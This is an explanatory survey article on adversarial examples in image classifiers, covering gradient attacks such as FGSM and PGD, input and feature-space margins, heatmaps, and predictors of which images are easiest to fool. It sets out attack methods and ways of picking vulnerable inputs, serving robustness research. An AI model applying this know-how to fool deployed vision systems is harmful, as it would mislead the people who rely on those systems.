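# Heatmaps and feature-space distance as explanations of why particular inputs are vulnerable to adversarial attacks

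## Adversarial attacks, feature vectors and heatmaps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that barely visible changes could make image classifiers mislabel pictures they had previously labelled correctly. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and moved each pixel value up or down by 0.007, about one step on the 8-bit scale of ordinary image files. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

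An adversarial attack fools a model on some images but not others, even when the model and the permitted amount of change stay the same. Researchers have tried to explain the difference by measuring how close an image lies to another class in the model's internal representation, and by using heatmaps, which score each pixel or region by its importance to the model's output. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, many of them small networks that sort thumbnail images into ten classes. Larger systems are also vulnerable. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that language models that take in images through a vision network score close to zero under attack if they have not been hardened against it.

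### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, with one entry for each pixel and colour channel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, describe the network as two parts in sequence. A feature extractor h, which contains every layer but the last, turns x into a second list, h(x). This list is the feature vector: the activations, or output values, of the last layer before the class scores. A linear layer then computes one score for each class k,

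fₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ,

where wₖ is a list of weights and bₖ a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A further function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities, and the 57.7% for "panda" is one of these.

The decision boundary is the set of points at which two classes tie for the highest score, and the label changes when an input crosses it. The boundary can have a very complicated shape in pixel space because h is a long chain of nonlinear steps. In feature space, only the linear layer remains, so the boundary between any two classes is flat.

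Attacks and many heatmaps rely on the gradient. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which a chosen output, such as the score for "panda", rises or falls as that value increases. A single backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 rates. They hold only very close to x, and may be different after a larger step.

### Budgets, norms and the input margin

An attacker who can change an image without limit can produce any label, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed. A norm measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the usual budgets for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten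 classes, they are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, the budget is 4/255 in ℓ∞.

An image can resist attacks under one norm and be vulnerable to attacks under the other, because the two limits allow different changes. The ℓ∞ limit allows a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. That change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can instead change a single value by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

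To alter the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues used the formula

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image. Every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

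Both attacks search within a fixed budget for a change that makes the model give a wrong label. The input margin is the size of the smallest change δ for which x + δ gets a different label from x, which is the distance from the image to the decision boundary in pixel space. A vulnerable input is an unmodified input whose input margin is no larger than the budget. Computing the exact margin of a deep network takes too long to be practical, so researchers estimate it with attacks. Because the definition requires only a change of label, an image that the model already misclassifies also has an input margin.

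### Standard and robust models

A standard model has learned from ordinary data alone. A robust model has gone through training meant to make it withstand adversarial examples, usually adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as a contest between two optimisations: choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over images x with labels y, of

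max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ within the budget.

The inner maximisation is an attack on one image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the attack does less damage. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the network on the resulting adversarial images.

Standard and adversarially trained models behave so differently that a finding about one may not carry over to the other. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, on photographs of 200 bird species. At the smallest attack budget in the comparison, the standard version's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.15%, while the adversarially trained version's fell from 34.6% to 27.8%. When nearly every image is vulnerable, a yes-or-no vulnerability label no longer distinguishes between images,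 and Ngnawé and colleagues accordingly doubt that input margins mean much on models with no accuracy left under attack. Margins on a standard model can still differ between images, but detecting the differences requires smaller attack budgets.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four robust ImageNet classifiers on a sample of 1,000 images. The best of them, Swin-L, labelled 797 correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it still labelled 623 correctly. Diagnosing vulnerability requires identifying how the 174 images that the model mislabels only when attacked differ from those 623.

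A robust classifier is one whose predictions are stable within a stated perturbation budget. Robust models are less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared them with standard models of the same or a similar architecture and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and budget. Robustness also doesn't make a classifier label images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of their four classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated to make it disagree with another model, each classifier matched a participant's choice about half the time, which is chance level. The majority view of the other participants matched that choice at least 85% of the time.

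### Three separate questions

Much of the theory concerns why models are vulnerable at all. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to linearity in high dimensions. Suppose a model computes a linear score from 150,528 pixel values, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If each value moves by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, because the effects of many negligible changes add up. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that standard training rewards any pattern in the data that helps to predict the class, including patterns that people cannot see and that a small change can reverse. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, add another cause, blind spots peculiar to one trained model. *Adversarial Examples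 Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes vulnerability to interference inside networks that represent more patterns than they have neurons. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes it to the high dimension of the sets of images that a network treats as one concept. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the field accepts that no single account explains every case.

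None of these theories, as it stands, tells two images on the same model apart. Why this input is more vulnerable than that one is a separate question, and it is the one that feature-space distances and heatmaps mainly have to answer here. The linear case shows how the two questions divide. For a linear classifier with two classes, the input margin in the ℓ2 norm is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

The denominator, the length of the weight vector, depends only on the model and is the same for every image. The numerator is the lead of the image's class over the rival class, which varies by image. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) accordingly summarizes the linear theory as the view that vulnerability arises when the input lies close to the boundary. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) applies the same idea by setting each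 training image's perturbation budget according to how near the boundary the image seems to be.

In a deep network, the rate at which the scores change with the input also varies from place to place. An image may be vulnerable because its top score has only a small lead, because the scores change quickly around it, or both. Saying that an image is vulnerable because it lies near the boundary in pixel space only repeats the definition of the input margin. An explanation requires some other difference between the images, such as their positions in feature space or the pixels on which their scores depend.

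An attacked input sometimes receives a particular wrong label because the attacker chose it. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, made AlexNet, an early deep classifier, label a whole set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". But some labels are easier to reach than others. *Massif* (2020), which presents a tool for inspecting attacked networks, gives the example of a basketball, which is easier to turn into an orange than into a truck because basketballs and oranges share a shape and a colour. It also describes a panda that is misclassified as an armadillo, where one internal feature responds both to black and white patches and to scales. Comparing the network before and after the attack can reveal such a link, but it does not explain why that panda was easier to push over the decision boundary than another panda.

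### What each tool claims to show

The distance tool measures how far an unaltered image's feature vector lies from the decision boundary in feature space, or from the feature vectors of images in other classes. The claim is that an image close to another class in feature space needs only a small pixel change to cross into that class. This assumes that h roughly preserves the order of distances. If h stretches the space around one image more than around another, two images with equal distances in feature space can have quite different input margins, so the claim needs testing on each model.

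A heatmap is meant to show which pixels the output depends on. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made one from the size of the gradient at each pixel and interpreted it in two ways. They described the bright pixels as those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", which concerns sensitivity and is close to what an attacker wants to know. They also expected those pixels to coincide with the object, and they did so often enough to be useful. In a contest for locating objects, they drew boxes from the heatmaps of a network trained only on image labels and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. But the two interpretations can conflict, since a score can be highly sensitive to pixels that have nothing to do with the object.

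The input margin is a single number per image, as is the distance tool's output, while a heatmap shows how importance is distributed within an image. Software usually rescales the heatmap for display, which removes the overall size of the gradient, the part most relevant to the margin. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) lists further weaknesses, including instability and limited faithfulness to the model.

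### Two ambiguous words: "noise" and "feature"

People often ask whether a vulnerable decision depends on the object or on noise. "Noise" can mean the background, such as the green leaves behind a monarch butterfly in an example from *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019). The leaves are visible to anyone, but they are the wrong evidence for the label.

The word can also refer to patterns that people cannot see but that help predict the class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) calls them "noise-like", although for training they are signal. Such patterns may lie entirely within the outline of the butterfly, so a heatmap that highlights only the butterfly does not rule them out.

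Random noise is much less likely to cause errors than adversarial changes of similar size. In tests on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two small networks, while adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of each to zero. This is because most of the effects of random changes cancel out. In the linear example, moving each of the 150,528 values by 0.007 in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 0.03, compared with 10.5 for the adversarial change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that linear classifiers tolerate random noise about √d times as large as an adversarial change, where d is the number of input values. Training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a digit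 classifier trained this way still failed on 86% to 90% of them, against 17.9% after adversarial training.

"Feature" can mean a pattern in the data, whether or not a given network has learned it, or a unit or activation inside a network. Some papers use both meanings. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an input, for instance a score for how furry the animal in a picture is, but in their experiments they equate a network's features with the activations of its last hidden layer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) likewise uses the word for a single unit of that layer, but refers separately to the information itself.

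The activations in a feature vector need not correspond one to one with patterns in the data. Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units. The images grouped by a random combination had as much visibly in common as those grouped by a single unit, so a recognisable pattern need not belong to any one unit. It is safer to use "feature vector" only for the activations and to call a regularity in the data a "predictive pattern". The distance between two feature vectors is then a property of one trained model, and further evidence is needed to show which patterns in the images produced it.

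## Finding out which inputs are vulnerable

To explain why some images are vulnerable and others are not, researchers first have to identify the vulnerable ones. Usually they attack every image with the same perturbation budget and record which labels change. Alternatively, they search for the smallest change to each image that alters its label. Either method can show that an image is vulnerable, but failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that none exists.

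### Estimating the input margin with attacks

Suppose PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, makes a classifier label a picture of a frog "bird". The picture's input margin is then at most 8/255, so it is a vulnerable input. If PGD fails, the margin may still be within the budget, because PGD follows the gradient from a starting point and can miss a change that would have succeeded. More steps, new starting points or a different attack can add images to the list of vulnerable inputs but cannot remove any. Only a mathematical proof that covers every change within the budget can show that an image is not vulnerable, and such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks.

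A minimum-change attack has no fixed limit and instead makes the change as small as it can. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, used one that minimises

1 / L(x + δ) + κ · ‖δ‖₂

over all changes δ that produce a wrong label and keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the loss L rises, while the second term penalises large changes. The weight κ sets the balance between the two, and the program searches for a suitable value as it runs. The length of the resulting change is an upper bound on the input margin. The boundary is at most that far away, and it may be closer in a direction that the search missed.

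Published perturbation sizes can exceed the margin for other reasons. An attack aimed at one class may miss a nearer one. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a widely used minimum-change method, has a setting for how far the wrong class's score must lead, and a high value pushes the image well past the boundary. These sizes may still rank images sensibly, but they are poor estimates of the margin.

### Ranking images on a standard model

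Paiton and colleagues ran their attack on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, using a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The standard network's accuracy was 95.3% without an attack and zero at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.4% at the same budget.

At smaller budgets, the standard network's accuracy was 51.4% at 0.1 and 1.9% at 0.25. This means that about 46% of the images it labelled correctly before the attack had an estimated margin of 0.1 or less, and another 52% had one between 0.1 and 0.25. Margins on the robust network covered a much wider range, with accuracy of 86.3% at 0.1, 36.3% at 1 and 2.7% at 2.

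Ngnawé and colleagues had doubts about margins on models with no accuracy left under attack. Those doubts would be justified if different attacks ranked the images differently. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, checked this on three standard architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They ranked images by the smallest successful perturbation, once with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and once with PGD. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was between 0.84 and 0.95. It stayed above 0.8 for quite different methods, including the Carlini–Wagner attack and one that makes large changes to a few pixels.

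The sizes themselves varied more between attacks. Raina and Gales called an image attackable if the one-step attack succeeded with a change below 0.05, and robust if it needed more than 0.39. For PGD, which finds smaller changes, they had to lower these limits to 0.03 and 0.10. An image's rank is therefore more informative than its label at any one budget. Even when the attacks agree, they could all miss the same nearby stretch of boundary, because they all use gradients of the same network.

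### How much images differ

The largest comparison of individual images tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models. An adversarial example made on one model transfers if a second model that labelled the original image correctly gets the altered one wrong. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues used the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven standard models, ranging from AlexNet to the vision transformers ViT-B and ViT-L, all labelled correctly. For each image, they ran three attacks on every model, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class, and checked at each step whether any of the other six models had changed its label.

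Seven models give 42 ordered pairs, so an image can have between 0 and 42 successful transfers per attack. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images had fewer than 5 successful transfers and 1,743 had more than 25. The images with more than 25 also tended to need smaller changes, although the correlation was mild.

Ozbulak and colleagues then sorted the images by the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest. They called the tenth with the lowest ratios "hard" and the tenth with the highest "fragile". The percentages below are the average shares of images whose adversarial examples transferred between the two vision transformers. MI-FGSM is similar to PGD but also carries over the direction of earlier steps.

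| Attack | Made on | Tested on | Hard images | All images | Fragile images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ViT-L | ViT-B | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD | ViT-B | ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | ViT-L | ViT-B | 12.3% | 26.7% | 56.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | ViT-B | ViT-L | 3.8% | 14.6% | 44.2% |
| MI-FGSM | ViT-L | ViT-B | 78.4% | 84.6% | 91.2% |
| MI-FGSM | ViT-B | ViT-L | 50.3% | 63.6% | 75.7% |

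The gap between hard and fragile images is narrowest for MI-FGSM, which succeeds so often that there is less room for images to differ. It is far wider for transfer between some of the older networks. When PGD examples made on AlexNet were tested on SqueezeNet, a small network of similar accuracy, 5.6% of those made from hard images transferred, compared with 94.0% of those made from fragile images.

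The ℓ∞ budget was 38/255, more than nine times the 4/255 now usual for ImageNet, so the fragile images may not be the same ones that are fragile under a small budget. The groups are also based on the models' class probabilities rather than the attack results, so the table shows how well one simple predictor separates the images. Grouping them by attack results would give wider gaps.

With a budget that large, even unoptimised changes to an image often changed a model's label. Ozbulak and colleagues applied random noise and uniform brightness shifts within the same limit, trying several times for each image. At least one of the seven models changed its label on 9,615 of the 19,025 images. Random noise rarely has this effect at ordinary budgets, but here the changes were large, each image was tried several times, and only one of the seven models had to fail.

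The differences are large enough to distort comparisons between attacks. Many papers test an attack on about 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of that size and found that the transfer rate for the same attack and models differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the most and least favourable samples.

### Predicting vulnerability without running the attack

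Searching for an image's margin, the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, takes many gradient computations, so researchers have looked for predictors of vulnerability that need less computation. A predictor can be accurate without explaining the vulnerability, just as a barometer can predict a storm without explaining it. To explain why an image is vulnerable, a predictor must identify a property that, when changed, also changes the margin.

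The probability ratio used by Ozbulak and colleagues is a simple function of the logit margin. Under PGD, it correlated at 0.58 with the number of successful transfers and at −0.64 with the ℓ2 size of the smallest change that transferred. These correlations are moderate and leave more than half of the variation between images unexplained.

#### Counting useful pixels

An early attempt to score single inputs is the adversarial distance of Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It comes out of their attack, which repeatedly picks pixels to brighten until the network gives a chosen wrong label t. A pixel i is useful if brightening it raises the output for t and lowers the sum of the outputs for all other classes. Its score, S(x, t)[i], is the product of the two rates of change, taken as a positive number, and the score is zero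 if either condition fails. The adversarial distance is

A(x, t) = 1 − (1/M) · Σᵢ 1[S(x, t)[i] > 0],

where M is the number of pixels and 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, A is a proportion: the share of pixels that are of no use to the attacker at the first step. A value near 1 means that few pixels help, which should make the image hard to push into class t.

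Papernot and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet, a small early network, using MNIST handwritten digits. Their attack produced the chosen label in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. To measure how hard it was to turn each digit into each of the others, they reran the attack with nine limits on the number of changed pixels and combined the success rates with the average share of pixels changed. Digits 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, and 1, 7 and 9 were easy. They then averaged A over 1,000 images for each pair of digits and compared the resulting grid with the measured difficulties.

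The two grids looked similar, which is evidence about pairs of classes. It does not show that A can tell two handwritten 7s apart, which is what Papernot and colleagues proposed it for. The formula also gives reason to doubt that it can, because it includes only whether a pixel helps, not how much, and leaves out how far ahead the current class is. In a linear classifier, the scores change at the same rates everywhere, so if A is computed from those scores, it has the same value for every image, even though the images' input margins differ.

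The researchers' observations suggest that the original class's lead in probability matters. They tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that, for difficult pairs of original and target digits, the input needed more change to leave the original class but about the same amount to then reach the target. The network was more confident about some digits than others, and the researchers connected the difference in difficulty with that confidence.

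#### Counting small gradients

Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, also count pixels, but they use the gradient of the loss. Their zero gradient percentage is the share of pixel values at which the gradient is below a threshold and counts as zero. Images with a low percentage, where the loss responds to many pixels, tended to be more vulnerable. Across the datasets tested, images with the lowest percentages were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly chosen ones. The measure also transferred between architectures, so an attacker could compute it on a substitute model to choose images before attacking the real one.

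The gradient of the standard training loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores, and the weights shrink towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. An image that the model classifies correctly with high confidence therefore tends to have small gradients everywhere and a high zero gradient percentage. In a linear classifier, this is the only reason the percentage can vary between images, but in a deep network it also reflects how quickly the scores change around each image.

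This makes the measure more explanatory than the adversarial distance, because the margin depends on both the lead and the rate of change. But the percentage combines the two, so a low value isn't enough to tell whether an image is vulnerable because the model was unsure about it or because its scores are unusually sensitive to the pixels. The percentage also describes only the image's immediate surroundings, and the gradient may change before an attack reaches the boundary.

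#### Training a detector

Raina and Gales trained small neural networks to detect vulnerable images. They ran each image through three trained classifiers and used the feature vectors from each classifier to train a separate detector for images that the one-step attack could break with a change below 0.05. They trained another set of detectors to recognise robust images, which needed a change above 0.39. They then tested the detectors on new images and a fourth classifier, a wide ResNet, that was not used to train them. For comparison, they also predicted vulnerability from low confidence, meaning a low probability for the predicted class.

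They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are attackable with the share of attackable images that the method flags. For attackable images on CIFAR-10, the wide ResNet's confidence scored 0.693 and the detectors scored 0.683. On CIFAR-100, the detectors scored 0.874 and the confidence scored 0.845. These scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every image already gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) when a share p of the images is attackable. If p is 70%, that is 0.82.

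The results for robust images varied more. On CIFAR-100 the detectors scored 0.385 and the wide ResNet's confidence scored 0.134, but on CIFAR-10 confidence scored higher, at 0.501 to the detectors' 0.435. Raina and Gales concluded that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the decision boundary. Their CIFAR-100 results support this, but their CIFAR-10 results are mixed.

On both datasets, the detectors scored highest for images that were attackable, or robust, on all four classifiers. Images that were attackable only on the wide ResNet made up less than 1% of the test images, judging by the F1 scores of 0.018 or lower. Much of what makes a CIFAR image easy to attack therefore seems to come from the image, or from what similar classifiers learn about it, rather than from chance effects of one training run.

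The success of the detectors also means that feature vectors contain some information about vulnerability, but it does not show what that information is. A detector outputs the probability that an image is attackable, and its weights are no easier to interpret than the classifier's. The detectors therefore do not explain why particular images are vulnerable, but their predictions can make adversarial training more efficient. When Raina and Gales used the predictions to choose which training images to attack, attacking only 40% of the images gave robustness competitive with attacking all of them.

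#### Measuring the texture of the object

Object Texture Intensity (OTI) requires no access to the classifier under attack. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, started from the observation that images seem easier to attack when the object is small or has little texture. They combined the two properties in one formula:

OTI(x) = (1 / (C·H·W)) · ‖object(x) ⊙ (f ∗ x)‖₁.

C, H and W are the number of colour channels, the height and the width of the image. The term f ∗ x is the image after a Sobel filter, which gives large values where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, such as at edges and in rough textures. The mask object(x) is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the two pixel by pixel (⊙) removes the background, and the norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values that remain. A low score predicts a vulnerable image. For ImageNet, the mask came from a separate network that finds the most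 conspicuous object in an image.

Liang and colleagues ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by OTI, made adversarial examples on one model and tested them on eight others, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. On the lowest-scoring 10% of images, the attacks' average success rate was 13.39 percentage points higher than on randomly chosen images. The difference was 12.24 points on six adversarially trained models and 6.79 points when the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class. All these figures come from a single run. Object size was generally a better predictor than texture, and combining the two was better than using either alone. The ranking also worked on 200 images from a medical task in which networks outline growths in the gut.

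Part of the gain may come from images that the model already misclassified before the attack, because the success rate includes every image with a wrong label afterwards. Small and faint objects are harder to classify even without an attack, as Liang and colleagues note, so a low-OTI sample probably contains more images that were already misclassified. Ozbulak and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding every image that any of their models misclassified.

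OTI is the only one of these predictors that describes something visible in the picture, and Liang and colleagues offer two reasons why it might work. Shrinking or blurring an object removes evidence for its class, which should bring the image closer to the boundary. Adversarial changes also consist largely of fine detail, so an object with strong detail may be harder to overwhelm. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments only rank existing photographs. A direct test would shrink or blur the object in one photograph and measure whether its input margin falls. Even a positive result would not explain why an image is vulnerable on one model and resistant on another, because OTI gives an image the same score for every classifier.

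### The boundary in other directions

All of these predictors estimate one number per image, either a margin or a chance of success. Two images with the same input margin can still have very different decision boundaries around them. Paiton and colleagues examined this by continuing the search after finding the nearest boundary point. They looked for the next-smallest successful change at right angles to the first, then one at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50 directions for each of their 100 images.

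On the standard network, the boundary was almost as close along many of these directions as along the shortest one. Changes with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 reduced accuracy to 1.9% in the first direction and 10.5% in the tenth. The boundary was also close along random combinations of these directions, at least where the altered image still had valid pixel values. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions. This is evidence against the early idea, which they trace to Szegedy and colleagues, that adversarial examples are isolated points.

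On the robust network, by contrast, the first direction reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 65.4% at a budget of 0.5, but the second reduced it only to 84.5% and the tenth to 87.2%. Many of the vulnerable images therefore had one short route across the boundary and no second one within the budget. An attack that misses the best direction, for instance because the attacker computed it on another model, would probably fail more often on such an image than on one with the same margin and dozens of short routes.

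The shape of the boundary helps to explain the contrast. If the boundary were a single flat surface, a step at right angles to the shortest route would run parallel to it and never reach it. An image can have several short routes at right angles to one another only if the boundary bends or there is more than one neighbouring class. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature at boundary points near 50 of the images. At every point the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and it bent more sharply in the directions the attack had found than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

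The margin also contains no information about which classes lie nearby. In the standard ResNet-50, the wrong labels around pictures of cars varied little, while those around pictures of trucks varied much more. After adversarial training, the variety increased for eight of the ten classes, and for six in a larger network.

The size of a change also doesn't indicate what it does to the picture. In one example for the robust network, a change of length 1.12 makes a ship look enough like a car to mislead a person at first glance. In another, a slightly larger change of length 1.2 leaves a horse clearly recognizable.

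## Measuring an input's distance to the decision boundary in feature space

The boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space, so a short formula gives an image's distance to it using the class scores and the last layer's weights. Relating that distance to pixels is harder, because an attacker can change the feature vector only by changing the image.

### The distance to a flat boundary

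Let z = h(x) be the feature vector of an image that the model puts in class i. The lead of class i over another class j is

fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · z + bᵢ − bⱼ,

and the boundary between the two classes is where this lead is zero. Adding a change η to the feature vector changes the lead by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · η. By Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, the size of that change is at most

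‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖∗ · ‖η‖,

where ‖·‖ is the norm that measures η and ‖·‖∗ is its dual norm. A change in the best direction reaches this limit, so the shortest change that removes the whole lead has length

dᵢⱼ = (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖∗.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values, because limiting only the largest entry of a change lets every entry reach that limit at once.

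The feature-space margin is the smallest dᵢⱼ over all rival classes j. The nearest rival is not always the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the three highest scores are 6.0, 5.2 and 5.0, and the weight differences between the top class and the other two have norms of 4 and 10. The distance to the boundary with the second-ranked class is 0.8 / 4 = 0.20, and the distance to the boundary with the third-ranked class is 1.0 / 10 = 0.10. The third-ranked class is nearer because each unit of movement in feature space can close its score gap by 10 points, compared with 4 for the second-ranked class.

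The formula allows the feature vector to move anywhere, including to points that no image produces. For example, it allows negative values, even though the last hidden layer of many networks never outputs a negative number. The feature-space margin is therefore a lower bound on how far an attacker has to move the feature vector.

### When the logit margin can stand in

If ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖∗ has the same value C for every pair of classes, the feature-space margin is the logit margin divided by C. The two then rank images identically, and the logit margin is easier to compute. This condition always holds with two classes, but with more it depends on the trained weights. Ngnawé and colleagues compared both margins with estimated input margins on 26 robust CIFAR classifiers. Replacing the logit margin with the exact feature-space margin changed the rank correlation with the input margins by at most 0.04,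 and by at most 0.01 on the CIFAR-100 models.

Neither feature-space distance nor the logit margin has a natural scale. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) explains that multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant can make the distances measured between them arbitrarily large without changing any decision. Similarly, multiplying all the last layer's weights and biases by 10 makes every logit margin ten times as large without changing a label or a feature-space distance. So a margin of 3 on one network and 5 on another is not evidence that the second image is safer. Within one network, the scale is the same for every image, so the ranking is unaffected.

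### From feature space back to pixels

To turn a distance in feature space into one in pixel space, one has to know how much h stretches distances. Suppose that for any two images x and x′,

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

A function with this property is Lipschitz continuous with constant L. If x′ has a different label from x, its feature vector lies on or beyond a boundary, so it is at least the feature-space margin away from h(x). This gives

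input margin ≥ feature-space margin / L.

In the example above, the feature-space margin is 0.10. If L is 2, no pixel change shorter than 0.05 can alter the label. If L is 50, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than 0.002.

The bound is usually far below the true margin, because L has to cover the worst direction at the worst image. A local constant, which only has to hold near one image, gives a better bound, but Ngnawé and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can compute it. Using a single L for all images also leaves their ranking unchanged, so the bound adds a guarantee but no information about which images are more vulnerable.

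Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, derive a related bound from the class scores alone. Suppose a change to the image shifts the list of scores by Δ. For the label to flip, the fall in the top score and the rise in a rival's score must together make up at least the logit margin γ. For a given length of Δ, their sum is greatest when the two are equal, so a flip requires

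γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂.

If an image has a logit margin γ of 0.8, its scores have to move by at least γ/√2 ≈ 0.57 to change the predicted class. If the scores change by at most L′ per unit of pixel change, a perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of ε can't change the prediction for an image with γ > √2 · L′ · ε.

All these bounds involve a rate of change as well as a margin, and a large margin does not imply a low rate. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, proved that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large logit margin, an arbitrarily low loss and an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant at the same input. Such an input isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the scores might be changing quickly in the top class's favour. But they can also change quickly against it. Suppose that changing one pixel by t leaves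 the top class with a lead of 10 − 1000t on one image and 1 − t on another. The first image starts with ten times the lead, yet its label changes at t = 0.01, while the other image's label changes only at t = 1.

Some training methods therefore act on both quantities. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) adds one penalty for logit margins below 1 and another for predictions that change when the image does. Asante and colleagues alter each training image, such as by flipping or shifting it, and divide the change in its scores by the change in its pixels. Running PGD only on the 20% to 30% of images with the highest ratios gave robust accuracy comparable to or better than competing methods. The ratio is a crude measure of vulnerability because flipping an image usually changes its pixels far more than an adversarial budget allows.

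### The first-order estimate

The gradient supplies a rate of change for each image. Write g for the lead of class i over class j as a function of the pixels. Very close to x,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ.

This has the same form as the lead in feature space, with the gradient in place of wᵢ − wⱼ. The same argument gives an estimated distance of

g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖∗,

and the smallest value over all rival classes is the first-order estimate of the input margin. If the nearest rival is the class with the second-highest score, the estimate is the logit margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient.

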